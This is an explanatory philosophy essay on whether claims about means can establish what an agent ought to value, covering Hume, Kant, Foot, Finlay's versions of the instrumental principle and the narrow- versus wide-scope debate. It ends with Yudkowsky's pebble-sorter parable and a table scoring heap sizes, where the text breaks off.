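# From Instrumental "Should" to Objective "Ought": Can Claims About Means Show What an Agent Ought to Value?

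## What the step from "you should, given your goals" to "you ought to have this goal" requires

Most practical reason, or reasoning about what to do, concerns means. Someone who wants to catch the 9:15 train and lives twenty minutes from the station should leave by 8:55. Philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, call this "should" a hypothetical imperative because it applies to the traveller only if the traveller has a certain goal, or end. "You ought to care whether your sister lives" is a different sort of claim. It refers to no further goal that caring would serve, and a brother who answers "but I don't" has not refuted it. A "should" that applies to an agent whatever their ends is called a categorical imperative.

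Hardly anyone doubts that there are true claims about when someone should leave to catch a train. Whether there are also true claims about what people ought to care about, beyond what they do care about, is an old dispute in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral and evaluative claims mean and what could make them true. Deriving claims about goals from claims about means would therefore be a significant result. If an argument could give claims about goals the same authority as "leave now", a person with bad goals would be making much the same mistake as a traveller who wants to catch the train but delays leaving.

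Philippa Foot (1972), in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, illustrates the gap with a traveller whom we advise to take a certain train because we believe he is going home. We withdraw the advice if we learn that he has decided to go somewhere else, that the train doesn't go to his town, or that there is a better way to get there. The advice depends on both his goal and a fact about trains. But we don't withdraw a moral "should" on hearing that the action does nothing for the man's interests or desires. An argument from "you should, given your goals" to "you ought to have this goal" must therefore start with advice that depends on a goal and reach a claim that holds whether or not the agent has that goal, which requires something else to support the claim in the goal's place.

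An end is a state of affairs or action that an agent aims at, and a means is whatever helps bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts causes, parts, and preconditions of an end as means. For example, flicking a switch is a means to lighting a room, playing one measure is a means to playing the sonata, and registering for a conference is a means to attending it. Something has terminal value for an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent values it because it helps bring about something else the agent values.

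### The penicillin calculation

English is not much help in keeping the two kinds of value apart. "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" use the same verb. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, gets around this by writing down a very small decision system in which they cannot be confused. It has four parts:

- **Outcomes.** The sister lives, or the sister dies.
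- **Actions.** Give her penicillin, or don't.
- **A utility function.** This assigns a number to each outcome, representing what the agent prefers and how strongly. Here it is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies.
- **Conditional probabilities.** With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living and a 0.1 chance of dying. Without it the chances are 0.3 and 0.7.

To get the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

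EU(give) = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9

EU(withhold) = (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3

The agent gives the penicillin because that action has the higher expected utility. Penicillin has no utility of its own. The 0.9 comes entirely from the utility of 1 assigned to the sister's living, weighted by probability.

Now change the inputs one at a time.

| Agent | Utility if she lives / dies | Chance she lives with / without penicillin | EU(give) | EU(withhold) |
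|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original brother | 1 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A brother who thinks penicillin harmful | 1 / 0 | 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| A brother who prefers her death | 0 / 1 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Two of these brothers withhold the drug. One thinks penicillin is harmful, and a doctor could change his view of the drug by correcting that belief. The other prefers that she die. He has no false belief for the doctor to correct, and his reasoning about how to get what he wants is sound.

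A line of algebra shows why more facts won't help with him. Write *a* for the utility of the sister's living and *b* for the utility of her dying, and keep the original probabilities:

EU(give) − EU(withhold) = (0.9*a* + 0.1*b*) − (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*) = 0.6(*a* − *b*)

The 0.6 comes from medicine, and better evidence might raise or lower it. But if penicillin is effective, which action ranks higher depends on whether *a* is larger than *b*. The agent brings that comparison to the calculation, and no step evaluates it.

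Instrumental value does not become terminal value, however much of it there is. The bare model has no instrumental values, because actions lead straight to outcomes. They return once the model includes chains of events. If B reliably leads to C, an agent that wants C can save effort by aiming at B. For Yudkowsky, instrumental value is only this planning shortcut, and the agent should drop it wherever B stops leading to C. Someone who wants chocolate from the supermarket wants to get into the car, but not by ripping the door off with a steam shovel. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* adds that instrumental values have no meaningful sum, since adding them risks counting the same value several times. The car keys, the drive and the open shop add no value beyond that of the chocolate they lead to.

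Yudkowsky, writing partly for programmers, calls a related mistake a type error. A philosopher claims that everyone is selfish. Someone brings up a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, and the philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice above the others. But "valued the choice" refers to the expected utility of an action, whereas the claim of selfishness was about the utility of outcomes. We can't infer from her ranking the action highest which outcome was the reason why (presumably her son's being alive, not some feeling of hers). The same mistake would invalidate a derivation about goals. "You should value this means" can be true in the sense that the means ranks highest, without implying anything about which outcomes to value.

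The expected-utility model describes how to choose once you have a utility function, but not where that function comes from. A criticism of goals therefore can't be derived from the expected-utility arithmetic alone. Utility functions may still be open to criticism on other grounds, since the model doesn't show otherwise.

### Having a reason and having coherent attitudes

Whether the brother who prefers his sister's death has gone wrong depends on which of two questions we mean, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is organised around keeping them separate. The first is whether his attitudes and actions fit together, which they do. The second is what he has reason to do, or ought to do. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude and does not merely explain it. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip use "structural rationality" for coherence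 and "substantive rationality" for what the second question is about, roughly reasonableness.

An agent can be coherent in intending to do something she has no reason to do. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of her contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Her intention to mix it with tonic and drink it is coherent, but on one natural view she has no reason at all to do so. A theory that ties reasons to desires can easily accommodate this case, because her mistake is about the facts.

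A madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war is a harder case. He knows that pressing a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for starting one, so he is coherent and well informed about the relevant facts. According to a desire-based theory, an agent's reasons all depend on what that agent wants or values, so if this really is his strongest desire, he ought to press the button. (Such theories disagree about whether to judge the means by the agent's beliefs or by the actual facts, which matters in the petrol case but not in this one.) According to a value-based theory, some ends are worth pursuing regardless of what the agent wants. Nuclear war is presumably not one of them, so the madman's desire does not make it true that he ought to press the button.

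The theories also disagree about ordinary examples, such as someone giving up smoking. One explanation is that she has a reason to quit only because she wants something like a healthy old age. Foot, who in 1972 had thought that a man might have no reason to be moral, later rejected this explanation. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, she came to think that the person who quits recognises a reason we all have to be concerned for our own future.

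Coherence is easy to confuse with reasons because we can criticise someone for incoherence without relying on a controversial theory of value. A traveller who intends to catch the train, believes he must leave now to do so, and stays on the sofa has gone wrong. But coherence requires only that his attitudes fit together, not that he keep any particular one, so he can meet the requirement either by getting up or by giving up on the train. Many philosophers distinguish coherence from reasons to avoid what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* calls "bootstrapping", where merely having a vicious attitude gives someone a reason to adopt further vicious attitudes. If coherence by itself generated reasons to take the means, the madman would acquire a reason to press the button just by intending the war.

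Reasons for an end carry over to the means. If you ought to visit your mother, and the train is the only way to get there, then you ought to take the train (with exceptions that depend on how the principle is worded). Both desire-based and value-based theorists can accept this. But the principle starts from an "ought" about the end and concludes with an "ought" about the means. The derivation in question is meant to go the other way, from claims about means to a claim about ends.

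### Three things "objective" can mean

People who think this step is possible often begin by observing that instrumental claims are objective. That is true in one of at least three relevant senses of "objective."

A claim can be objective in the sense that it is **true whatever anyone thinks of it**. "This action best serves your goals" is already objective in this sense. The woman with the petrol thinks the drink will give her what she wants, and she is mistaken. The claim is partly about her attitudes, since it mentions her goals, but its truth does not depend on anyone's opinion of whether it is true. Stephen Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, treats this as the most modest of four things that "moral realism" can mean. He separates it from the view that morality has authority over agents independently of their desires, which a philosopher can reject while accepting the modest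 kind of realism.

A "should" can also be objective in that it **applies whatever the agent wants**. The instrumental "should" is not objective in this way, as Foot's traveller shows. Moral judgments are, but Foot points out that rules of etiquette are too. One should answer a third-person invitation in the third person, even if one thinks the rule is silly. A club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room won't take it back on learning that the member resigns tomorrow and doesn't care about his reputation there. The "should" still applies to the member, but he may have no reason to follow it.

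That leaves **giving a reason to every agent**, including agents who don't care. People usually want this from morality but don't expect it from the smoking-room rule. In *Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) call it "authoritative" normativity, distinguish it from the "generic" normativity that club rules also have, and note that its existence is controversial. In *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, McPherson describes the authoritative norms as the ones that settle what to do.

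J. L. Mackie, the best-known sceptic about objective values, argued against this last kind. Richard Joyce (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's arguments for the moral error theory*, reads him as having no objection to categorical imperatives as such. The rules of chess and the practice of promising let us speak of requirements, and even reasons, that don't depend on a person's desires. But they do so because people maintain these institutions, which nobody is logically required to join. Mackie denied that there are requirements that "simply are there, in the nature of things" (quoted in Moberger 2017, *Not Just Errors*).

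A claim can be objective in either of these senses without being objective in the other. The claim about which action best serves your goals is true whatever anyone thinks of it, but it doesn't apply to people with other goals. The smoking-room rule applies to every member whatever he wants, but it exists only because of what people think and do. An argument that establishes objectivity in one sense and then assumes it in another is therefore missing a step.

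### How to check a derivation

The following questions help catch both that and the confusion between reasons and coherence in any argument that starts from claims about means and ends with a claim about what an agent ought to value.

1. Does the conclusion hold for an agent that lacks the end?
2. Does it say what to value, or only how attitudes must fit together?
3. Does it give that agent a reason, or only classify the agent by some standard?

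A claim can meet some of these requirements and fail another. "You should take this train" fails because it doesn't apply to anyone going elsewhere. "Either take the means or give up the end" applies to agents with any ends, including Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters, an imagined species that cares only about heaps of the correct size, but it doesn't require any of them to have different ends. A club's charter might require members to love the club above all else. That rule specifies something to value, and it covers even a member who feels nothing for the club. We can correctly call him a bad member, but he can agree and still not care. Foot thought the man who rejects morality was in much the same position. We can call him a villain, but not inconsistent. Nor need he be irrational, because on her 1972 account irrational action in some way defeats the agent's own purposes.

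The question about reasons is the hardest to apply, partly because the meaning of "reason" is no more fixed than that of "objective". Finlay (2024) argues in *Beyond Normativity* that "ought", "value", "reasons", "authority" and similar terms are all systematically ambiguous in the same four ways, and that philosophers repeat the same moves with each new term without making progress. If he is right, replacing "ought" with "has a reason" in an argument's conclusion doesn't advance the argument.

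What the step requires also depends on one's theory of reasons. On a desire-based theory, an agent with no desire that a goal would satisfy or serve has no reason to adopt it. A derivation must then either refute the theory or show that every agent has such a desire. On a value-based theory, an agent without one may well have a reason, but the goal's value supplies it, and the premises about means seem to add nothing. And if Mackie was right, no argument for a requirement "in the nature of things" can be sound, because its conclusion is false.

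## How to state an instrumental "should" precisely

Any argument from an instrumental "should" to an objective "ought" needs a premise about means, such as "you ought to take the means to your ends". Philosophers call this the instrumental principle. Nearly everyone accepts some form of it, but a true wording is surprisingly hard to find. The proposed wordings also differ in what they imply about people with bad ends, who matter most here.

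### Hume and Kant

The classic denial that reason can criticise an end comes from David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume holds that reason concerns truth and falsehood. A belief can be false because it represents something, but a passion (his word for desires and emotions alike) represents nothing, so it can't be false. Being angry is a condition, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. We call a passion unreasonable when it rests on the supposed existence of something that doesn't exist, or when we choose means that won't work because we are wrong about what causes what. In both cases, Hume thinks the fault lies in the false judgment and not in the passion. Without a false judgment, he finds nothing to criticise, even in a man who prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

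Hume also argues that learning that one thing causes another can't matter to us if we are indifferent to both. So on his view, knowledge of means can redirect a concern that someone already has, but it can't create one from nothing.

People often credit Hume with the view that the instrumental principle is the whole of practical reason. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality, many philosophers, including Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard, read him as rejecting even that principle. Kieran Setiya disputes this reading. Someone who knows what would serve his end but doesn't do it has made no false judgment, so by Hume's test he has done nothing contrary to reason.

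John Broome's example makes this hard to accept. A man intends to live, and he knows that his hotel is on fire and that the window is the only way out, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames kill him. If Hume is a sceptic about the instrumental principle, he must say either that this couldn't happen or that the man isn't irrational. Hume's test also seems to count some coherent people as irrational. A driver who wants to get to Memphis, and stays on a road because he falsely believes it leads there, is mistaken but coherent.

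The usual source for the principle is Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Whoever wills an end, Kant writes, also wills the indispensable means within his control, "insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions". He calls this proposition analytic, meaning roughly that it follows from the concepts in it. For example, you have to learn from geometry that reliably dividing a line into two equal parts requires drawing two arcs from its endpoints. But if you know this and fully will to divide the line, you also will to draw the arcs. That step requires no further knowledge of geometry, because to will something as your own effect is already to think of yourself as acting to bring it about.

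An instrumental "should" does not establish that its end is worth pursuing. Kant says a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are "of equal worth" insofar as each achieves its purpose. He also points out that we can always escape such a precept by giving up the aim.

Kant thinks every human being has happiness as an end by natural necessity, so advice about how to be happy is relevant to everybody, though he thinks nobody can say with certainty what would make them happy. He still classes the advice as hypothetical, because it recommends actions only as means. So on Kant's view, proving that all human beings share some end wouldn't turn a "should" about means into a categorical imperative.

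### From a rule of thumb to a formula

The most careful attempt to write the principle down comes from someone who doesn't believe in it. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, defends the sceptical Hume, and he builds the best version he can in order to show that it fails. He sets two conditions. It must be possible to violate the principle, since otherwise it couldn't guide anyone. It must also be an evidently reasonable thing to expect of people. He begins with the everyday version:

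IN(1): If x desires y, and z is a means to y, then x ought to do z.

This asks too much, because some means are beyond the agent's powers and others are unknown to the agent. If a hidden switch would open the door but you don't know it exists, you are not irrational for failing to press it. You could more fairly be called irrational if you pressed it without believing it would help. So the principle should cover only means that the agent believes are available and effective.

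Many ends also have several sufficient means. You can reach the next town by train, bus or bicycle, and nobody thinks you ought to do all three. One might say that you ought to take the best means, but then we need to know what "best" means: cheapest, easiest, most likely to work, most beautiful? Finlay requires only what is necessary. If train, bus and bicycle are the only ways to get there, then what you must do is take one of them. (He concedes in a footnote that choosing a worse means for no good reason may be irrational too, so his formula may leave something out.) That gives:

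IN(2): If x desires y, and believes z to be the necessary performable means to y, then x ought to do z.

Two of the remaining repairs are small. First, someone who tries to do z but trips because his shoelaces are tied together is clumsy, not irrational, so the principle should require only that he try. Second, if the means is something to do on Thursday, the principle should require it only on Thursday, and only if he still has the end then.

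The larger repair comes from a husband who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary. The only way he can get one is to steal it. He satisfies the "if" part of IN(2), so it follows without qualification that he ought to steal the ring. This can't be right. We often adopt ends before we know what they will cost, and the sensible response on finding out may be to give up the end. It's no help to reply that he can escape the "ought" by giving up on the ring, because while he wants it, IN(2) gives him only one thing to do. Finlay therefore writes the way out into the principle:

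According to IN(3), if x desires y at time t and believes then that z is the necessary means to y performable at t, x ought at t either to try to do z or to stop desiring y.

The trouble now is the word "desires". People have desires that they disapprove of and think they should not satisfy, and they can't switch them off at will. It is unreasonable to tell such a person to pursue the desire or get rid of it. Nor is the problem confined to bad desires. Suppose someone values world peace but believes that the only means to it is the slaughter of half the world's population. He despairs of peace. According to IN(3) he must also stop valuing it, which is absurd. What calls for the means is a commitment to the end, and Finlay settles on intention as the relevant kind of commitment:

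According to IN(4), if x intends at t to achieve y and believes at t that z is the necessary performable means to y, then x ought at t to intend to do z or to stop intending to achieve y.

Finlay thinks IN(4) is what people have in mind when they find the instrumental principle obvious, and that nobody can violate it. He argues that to intend an end is to intend to do whatever is necessary for it, so a person who doesn't intend what he believes to be the necessary means doesn't intend the end either. If a smoker resolves never to smoke again, starting now, and then lights a cigarette knowing that this breaks the resolution, Finlay cannot imagine that the smoker still intends, as he lights it, never to smoke again. More likely he has given up the end, or has replaced it with a new one ("this will be the last, I swear"), or is deceiving himself about the terms. If Finlay is right, IN(4) is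 a truth about what intending is, so it isn't a norm that anyone could follow or break.

Broome's singing man is the obvious counterexample to Finlay, who would have to say that the man has stopped intending to live. That description is odd but hard to refute, because our main evidence about what people intend is what they do. Most philosophers agree with Broome that instrumental irrationality happens. If they are wrong, the derivation has an immediate problem, because it would start from a psychological truth with no "ought" in it.

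### Narrow and wide scope

The ring example turns on where the word "ought" goes in the sentence. Logic makes this easier to see. Let

- E mean that the agent intends the end,
- B mean that the agent believes the end will come about only if he intends the means,
- M mean that the agent intends the means,
- O(...) mean that the agent ought to make what is in the brackets true.

With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if ... then", the two main versions of the principle are:

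Narrow scope: (E ∧ B) → O(M)

Wide scope: O(¬E ∨ ¬B ∨ M)

On the narrow version, someone who has the end and the belief ought to intend the means. On the wide version, everyone ought either to lack the end, to lack the belief, or to intend the means. IN(2) has the narrow form. IN(4) is a hybrid, because it applies only to agents who already have the end but allows them to drop it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. With narrow scope, the argument takes three lines:

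1. (E ∧ B) → O(M)
2. E ∧ B
3. Therefore O(M): he ought to intend to kill his rival.

This inference is modus ponens, so if the conclusion is false, one of the premises must be false too. The second premise only describes the ruler, so the false one would have to be the first. Philosophers call this move "detaching" the "ought". It leads to bootstrapping, in which the ruler seems to have given himself an obligation to murder merely by intending something that requires it.

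With wide scope the same facts lead nowhere:

1. O(¬E ∨ ¬B ∨ M)
2. E ∧ B

The ruler has the end and the belief, so unless he changes one of them, he can make the disjunction true only by making M true. It doesn't follow that he ought to make M true. Dreier compares this to a chess player in check, who must move the king, block the attack or capture the attacking piece. It doesn't follow that she must move the king. Likewise, the ruler can meet the wide-scope requirement by giving up his intention to stay in power.

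Schroeder (2012), in *Hypothetical Imperatives*, raises a problem for wide scope despite this apparently clear advantage. He compares the principle to a New York traffic law against turning right at a red light. A New York driver who waits for green complies with the law. A driver in Cairo neither complies with it nor breaks it, because it doesn't apply to him. A New Yorker who leaves for Cairo escapes the law rather than obeying it, and Schroeder thinks that giving up an end is like leaving New York. On a wide-scope view, by contrast, the requirement applies to every rational agent. He asks where such a requirement could come from, which he finds as puzzling as how New York could legislate for Cairo. He suggests instead that each agent has authority over herself, so that she commits herself to the means by intending an end and releases herself by giving up the end.

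There is a linguistic objection too. The English sentence "if you want to stay in power, you ought to kill him" looks like an ordinary conditional, and wide-scopers have to say that its logical form is something else. According to *Why 'Ought' Detaches*, wide-scope accounts make incorrect predictions about how we use such sentences. Its alternative is to let the "ought" detach, provided that we read it by the same standard in the premise and in the conclusion. We can then conclude that the ruler ought to kill his rival, as judged by what would keep him in power. That is no more alarming than Kant's remark about the poisoner, but it is also not the "ought" that a derivation about ends is after. (Finlay has a theory of the word "ought" along these lines, which a later section takes up.)

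### Which version Kant held

Both camps claim Kant's support. On the standard interpretation, due to Thomas Hill, Kant believed in a single wide-scope Hypothetical Imperative, which requires an agent to take the means or give up the end. *The Hypothetical Imperative?* (Schroeder 2005) gives three textual arguments that this interpretation is clearly mistaken.

- Kant thought that moral imperatives were uniquely puzzling because, unlike hypothetical ones, they don't rest on any presupposition about the agent's ends. But a wide-scope rule doesn't either. It applies to everyone, so it would itself be a categorical imperative. (Hampton accepts this consequence and concludes that Kant was wrong to think hypothetical imperatives any less mysterious.)
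- Kant distinguished "assertoric" imperatives, for ends the agent actually has, from "problematic" ones, for ends the agent might have. With wide scope, having the end makes no difference to what you ought to do, so it is hard to see why he bothered. He later withdrew the phrase "problematic imperative" as contradictory. With narrow scope that makes sense, since where there is no end there is no imperative.
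- A proposition is analytic, for Kant, if its subject already contains its predicate. He says that he is analysing the concept of willing an end. A wide-scope principle ascribes a property to all agents, so he would have had to analyse the concept of an agent.

But then the ruler seems to remain a problem for Kant, as does Schroeder's own example of a man who wills to be an axe-murderer and therefore ought to sharpen his axe. Schroeder replies that Kant has a way out which contemporary naturalists lack. Kant distinguishes the capacity for choice (*Willkür*), which can adopt any end, from the will as a faculty that gives itself laws (*Wille*). A person can choose murder, but *Wille* can never produce that end, because it fails the Categorical Imperative. In the relevant sense, then, nobody can will to be an axe-murderer, so no "ought" follows about sharpening the axe.

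This reply has two weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a poisoner who won't take the steps he believes necessary to kill his victim is incoherent in just the same way as a doctor who won't take the steps necessary to cure a patient. If the poisoner doesn't really will his end, Kant has no account of what is wrong with him. *Willing the End Means Willing the Means* adds the case of a parent whose end is innocent, to get a child's favourite toy for her birthday. Unknown to the parent, the toy is out of stock and the only way to get one is to steal it. The end passes Kant's test, and it still follows that the parent ought to will the theft. (This case depends on stating the principle in terms of the actual means. Finlay's restriction to believed means would block it.)

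Simon Rippon, who defends the wide-scope reading, grants that a wide-scope imperative applies to everyone, but says it can still count as hypothetical because it guides only people who have the end. *Willing the End Means Willing the Means* replies with the example of a man who hates exercise. He learns that he ought either to exercise or not to aim at building muscle, so he takes steps to make sure he never forms that aim. The imperative has guided him although he never had the end.

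A third possibility is that Kant held neither view. *Willing the End Means Willing the Means* reads his proposition as a description, on which someone who knows the necessary means but doesn't will it doesn't count as willing the end. That is close to Finlay's conclusion. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* also denies that Kant needed a general principle, but keeps the "ought". For example, someone determined to lose twenty pounds works out that he must give up chocolate. He still wants chocolate, so he experiences this necessity as a demand, which disappears if he abandons the diet.

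Leaving aside the historical question, Schroeder makes narrow scope safe by first screening the ends with the Categorical Imperative. An argument meant to show which ends an agent ought to have can't use that solution, because it would be assuming its conclusion.

### From ends one ought to have to their means

Another kind of principle starts from what an agent ought to do rather than what the agent intends. For example, you ought to take the train because you ought to visit your mother. The simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Ought Necessity, is that you ought to take any means necessary for something you ought to do. Philosophers say that the "ought" transmits from the end to the means.

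In a well-known objection from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986), Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He ought to review it, and he can't do so without accepting the invitation. But if he accepts, he almost certainly won't get round to writing the review. It doesn't seem that he ought to accept, even though accepting is a necessary means to something he ought to do. Professor Dispatch, who would write the review promptly, clearly ought to accept.

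Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that this verdict would require us to give up the principle that, if someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, it is possible to do the two together. Jackson and Pargetter hold both that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review and that he ought to decline, and he can't do both. Kiesewetter would rather say that Procrastinate ought to accept and ought to write the review, which leaves open whether a friend should give him that advice.

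Transmission to sufficient means is harder to defend. Suppose you ought to take a job in Alaska, and you could either fly there or travel free on a merchant ship. The plane ticket costs more than you would earn, so it isn't true that you ought to fly. A weaker view is that there is *some* reason to take any sufficient means and *some* reason to take any necessary means. But an argument by Ryan Millsap shows that these two claims together imply far too much. Suppose there is reason to visit your mother, and consider any other action, such as burning down the library.

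1. You can't visit your mother without doing this: visiting her or burning down the library. So there is some reason to do one or the other.
2. Burning down the library is sufficient for doing one or the other. So there is some reason to burn down the library.

The argument works for any action. Anyone who hopes to derive new ends by chaining together reasons for means therefore needs careful principles, because careless ones will support every end equally.

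Even Ought Necessity causes a problem when combined with wide scope. Suppose the ruler is psychologically unable to give up his intention to stay in power or his belief about what that takes. He can then satisfy the wide-scope requirement only by intending to kill the rival. If he really ought to satisfy it, and "ought" transmits to necessary means, he ought to intend the killing after all. Evers, in *Two objections to wide-scoping*, likewise argues that false "oughts" still detach on wide-scope readings, and that this weakens the case for wide scope.

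### Whether coherence gives anyone a reason

One could resist that argument by denying its first step. Perhaps rationality requires the ruler to be coherent, but it isn't true that he *ought* to be, in the sense of having a reason to be. Joseph Raz called instrumental rationality a myth in 2005. According to Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of a broader worry, which Niko Kolodny and Broome developed, about whether any kind of coherence matters in itself.

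Raz and Kolodny don't deny that something is amiss with people who won't take the means to their ends. Schroeder represents their sort of view as

O(¬E) ∨ O(¬B) ∨ O(M)

which looks like wide scope but has an "ought" attached to each part. Whenever someone is incoherent, at least one of the attitudes is wrong on its own account. Either he shouldn't have the end, or he shouldn't have the belief, or he should intend the means. A ruler who intends to stay in power and can't bring himself to intend the murder has an end that he ought to give up. He makes no additional mistake by being incoherent.

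This view is weakest when an end is merely permissible. Suppose you ought to take a can of beans from a shelf that has two equally good ones, and you intend to take the one on the left. That intention is permissible, but it's not true that you ought to have it. Now suppose you believe that to get that can you must intend to reach left, but you don't intend to. You are incoherent, but it's hard to find a particular attitude you ought to change. Some philosophers reply that having picked the left can gives you a small reason to take it, enough to break the tie. Others doubt that intentions create reasons so easily.

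Those who think that coherence does matter in itself face a question from Kolodny: what is the reason to be coherent? It isn't enough to show that a coherent *disposition* is useful, because a reason to have a disposition needn't be a reason to exercise it every time. The reason would also have to bear on beliefs and intentions at once. Reasons for belief are evidence that something is true, whereas reasons for intention have to do with what is valuable or wanted, and it is unclear what could be both. Jonathan Way's answer is that an end without the means wastes mental effort, such as the effort of monitoring one's progress. Michael Bratman's is that we have reason to govern ourselves, and that coherence is part of self-governance. (Korsgaard's answer, that coherence is part of being an agent at all, belongs to a later section.)

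Kolodny thinks coherence only appears to have authority. When we tell someone she is being irrational, we are pointing out what she already believes she has reason to do, so the criticism strikes her as compelling, though she may be wrong about her reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with a woman who intends to kill her boss and knows she ought to give up this intention, but instead forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for the killing. She has gone against her reasons and her own judgment about them. Yet she seems to have met *some* requirement that she was failing before, and Kolodny's account doesn't explain which.

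Raz can explain this because he treats coherence as a standard of proper functioning, like good eyesight, and her practical reasoning now works as it should. That doesn't settle whether she has any reason to be coherent on this occasion, and it's hard to believe that she does. But Raz's view has difficulty explaining why we usually tell incoherent people that they need to change something, which goes beyond judging how well they function.

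This dispute is still open. Sylvan reports that most philosophers in the current literature think that if there are any fundamental coherence requirements, the instrumental one is among them, but he doubts even that. So in the derivation, we can't simply treat a premise as modest as "be coherent" as a premise about what people have reason to do.

### What these principles imply about ends

Suppose, generously, that wide scope is correct and that everyone has a reason to comply with it. An agent can have the end or not, have the belief or not, and intend the means or not, which makes eight combinations. Wide scope rules out only having the end and the belief without intending the means. Of the other seven, three include the end and four don't.

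Adding more ends and more means doesn't help. An agent with no intentions at all satisfies every wide-scope requirement there could be, because "doesn't intend the end" is true of that agent every time. So no collection of these requirements, however large, implies that anyone ought to have any end. They don't condemn a particular end either, since an agent can also comply by keeping it and intending whatever it believes necessary. (A further rule against intending things one believes incompatible would exclude some combinations of ends, but the agent could still choose which to drop.)

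The narrow-scope reading supports more definite conclusions, but only about means, and only for agents who already have the end. The ruler may acquire a new aim, his rival's death. That death has instrumental value for him, and the aim will lapse if he loses interest in power.

Transmission starts from an end that one already ought to pursue, so it can't supply the first such end. It can, however, be used in reverse to show that an end is not one you ought to pursue. Suppose that improving a college's policy requires killing an old don who vetoes every change. If Ought Necessity is true, and it is not the case that you ought to kill the don, then it is not the case that you ought to improve the policy. Here a fact about means counts against an end, but only with the help of a premise about killing, which doesn't come from working out what would get the policy through.

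## The pebble-sorters: a test case with arbitrary goals

No version of the instrumental principle picks out an end that everyone ought to have. Some other argument might, and a good way to test such an argument is to apply it to an agent that reasons well but wants something we find pointless. Human villains make poor test cases because we tend to suspect that they are deceiving themselves or secretly share our values. Yudkowsky's August 2008 parable *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* invents a species that avoids this problem.

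### The parable

The pebble-sorters want to make correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. They can't explain what makes a heap correct. Nobody knows how they came to care, though Yudkowsky suggests runaway sexual selection, or that more powerful minds made them as a work of art. But all their philosophers hold that the only justified reason to eat, mate or take part in the economy is to get pebbles sorted. So they value correct heaps terminally and these other activities only instrumentally.

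The early pebble-sorters made small heaps of 23 or 29 pebbles. Then a leader named Biko made a heap of 91 gemstones, each of a different type and colour, and proclaimed it correct. His followers made many more heaps of 91. Over the next few centuries, the best-educated sorters came to feel that 91 was wrong, and they scattered all these heaps, including Biko's original. They somewhat regretted this because a few of the heaps were great works of art, but no civilisation since has seriously doubted the decision.

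Large heaps are harder to judge. Two countries fought a nuclear war over whether to build heaps of 1,957 pebbles. The war ended when a philosopher from the side that opposed these heaps placed a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19. Even the side that supported them reluctantly agreed to stop building them, at least for the time being.

Yudkowsky never uses the word "prime" in the story, and a few readers admitted in the comments that they had missed the pattern. The heaps that the sorters now accept all have a prime number of pebbles, so they can't be laid out as a rectangle with more than one row and more than one column. But 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103, so neither is prime, and the philosopher had given a complete proof.

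Some sorters, the Heap Relativists, deny that opinion about heaps has progressed. They think it has drifted at random and looks like progress only because each age condemns whatever differs from its own practice. They take the disagreement over large heaps as proof that nothing makes a heap of 91 incorrect. If someone protests "But... 13!", they answer that finding 13 persuasive is just another convention.

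The sorters are about to build self-improving artificial intelligence. The Relativists warn that the machines might decide that heaps of 8 are correct, and they want bombs strapped to every computer so that the sorters can force the machines to make heaps of 7. Most sorters find this absurd. They think a machine with a brain the size of a planet would surely see at a glance that 8 is incorrect. They think that even if Biko had built a machine to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, it would eventually become smart enough to notice the error and rewrite its utility function to favour 101 or 103.

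They have evidence for this. Richer and better-educated civilisations have come to agree about heaps that their ancestors disputed. The sorters' closest relatives, the Pebpanzees, make heaps of only 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect one of 9, and fish make no heaps at all. The sorters conclude that smarter creatures make better heaps, so they rush to combine algorithms at random until some kind of intelligence emerges.

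### What the arithmetic settles

When a sorter calls a heap correct, the word both describes the heap (it has a prime number of pebbles) and recommends it. We can separate the description from the recommendation by having three agents score the same heaps. The first values prime heaps. The second is the machine the sorters imagine Biko building, which values heaps of 91 pebbles. The third doesn't care about pebbles.

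| Heap size | Is it prime? | Prime-valuing agent | 91-making machine | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | No (2 × 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | No (3 × 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 91 | No (7 × 13) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

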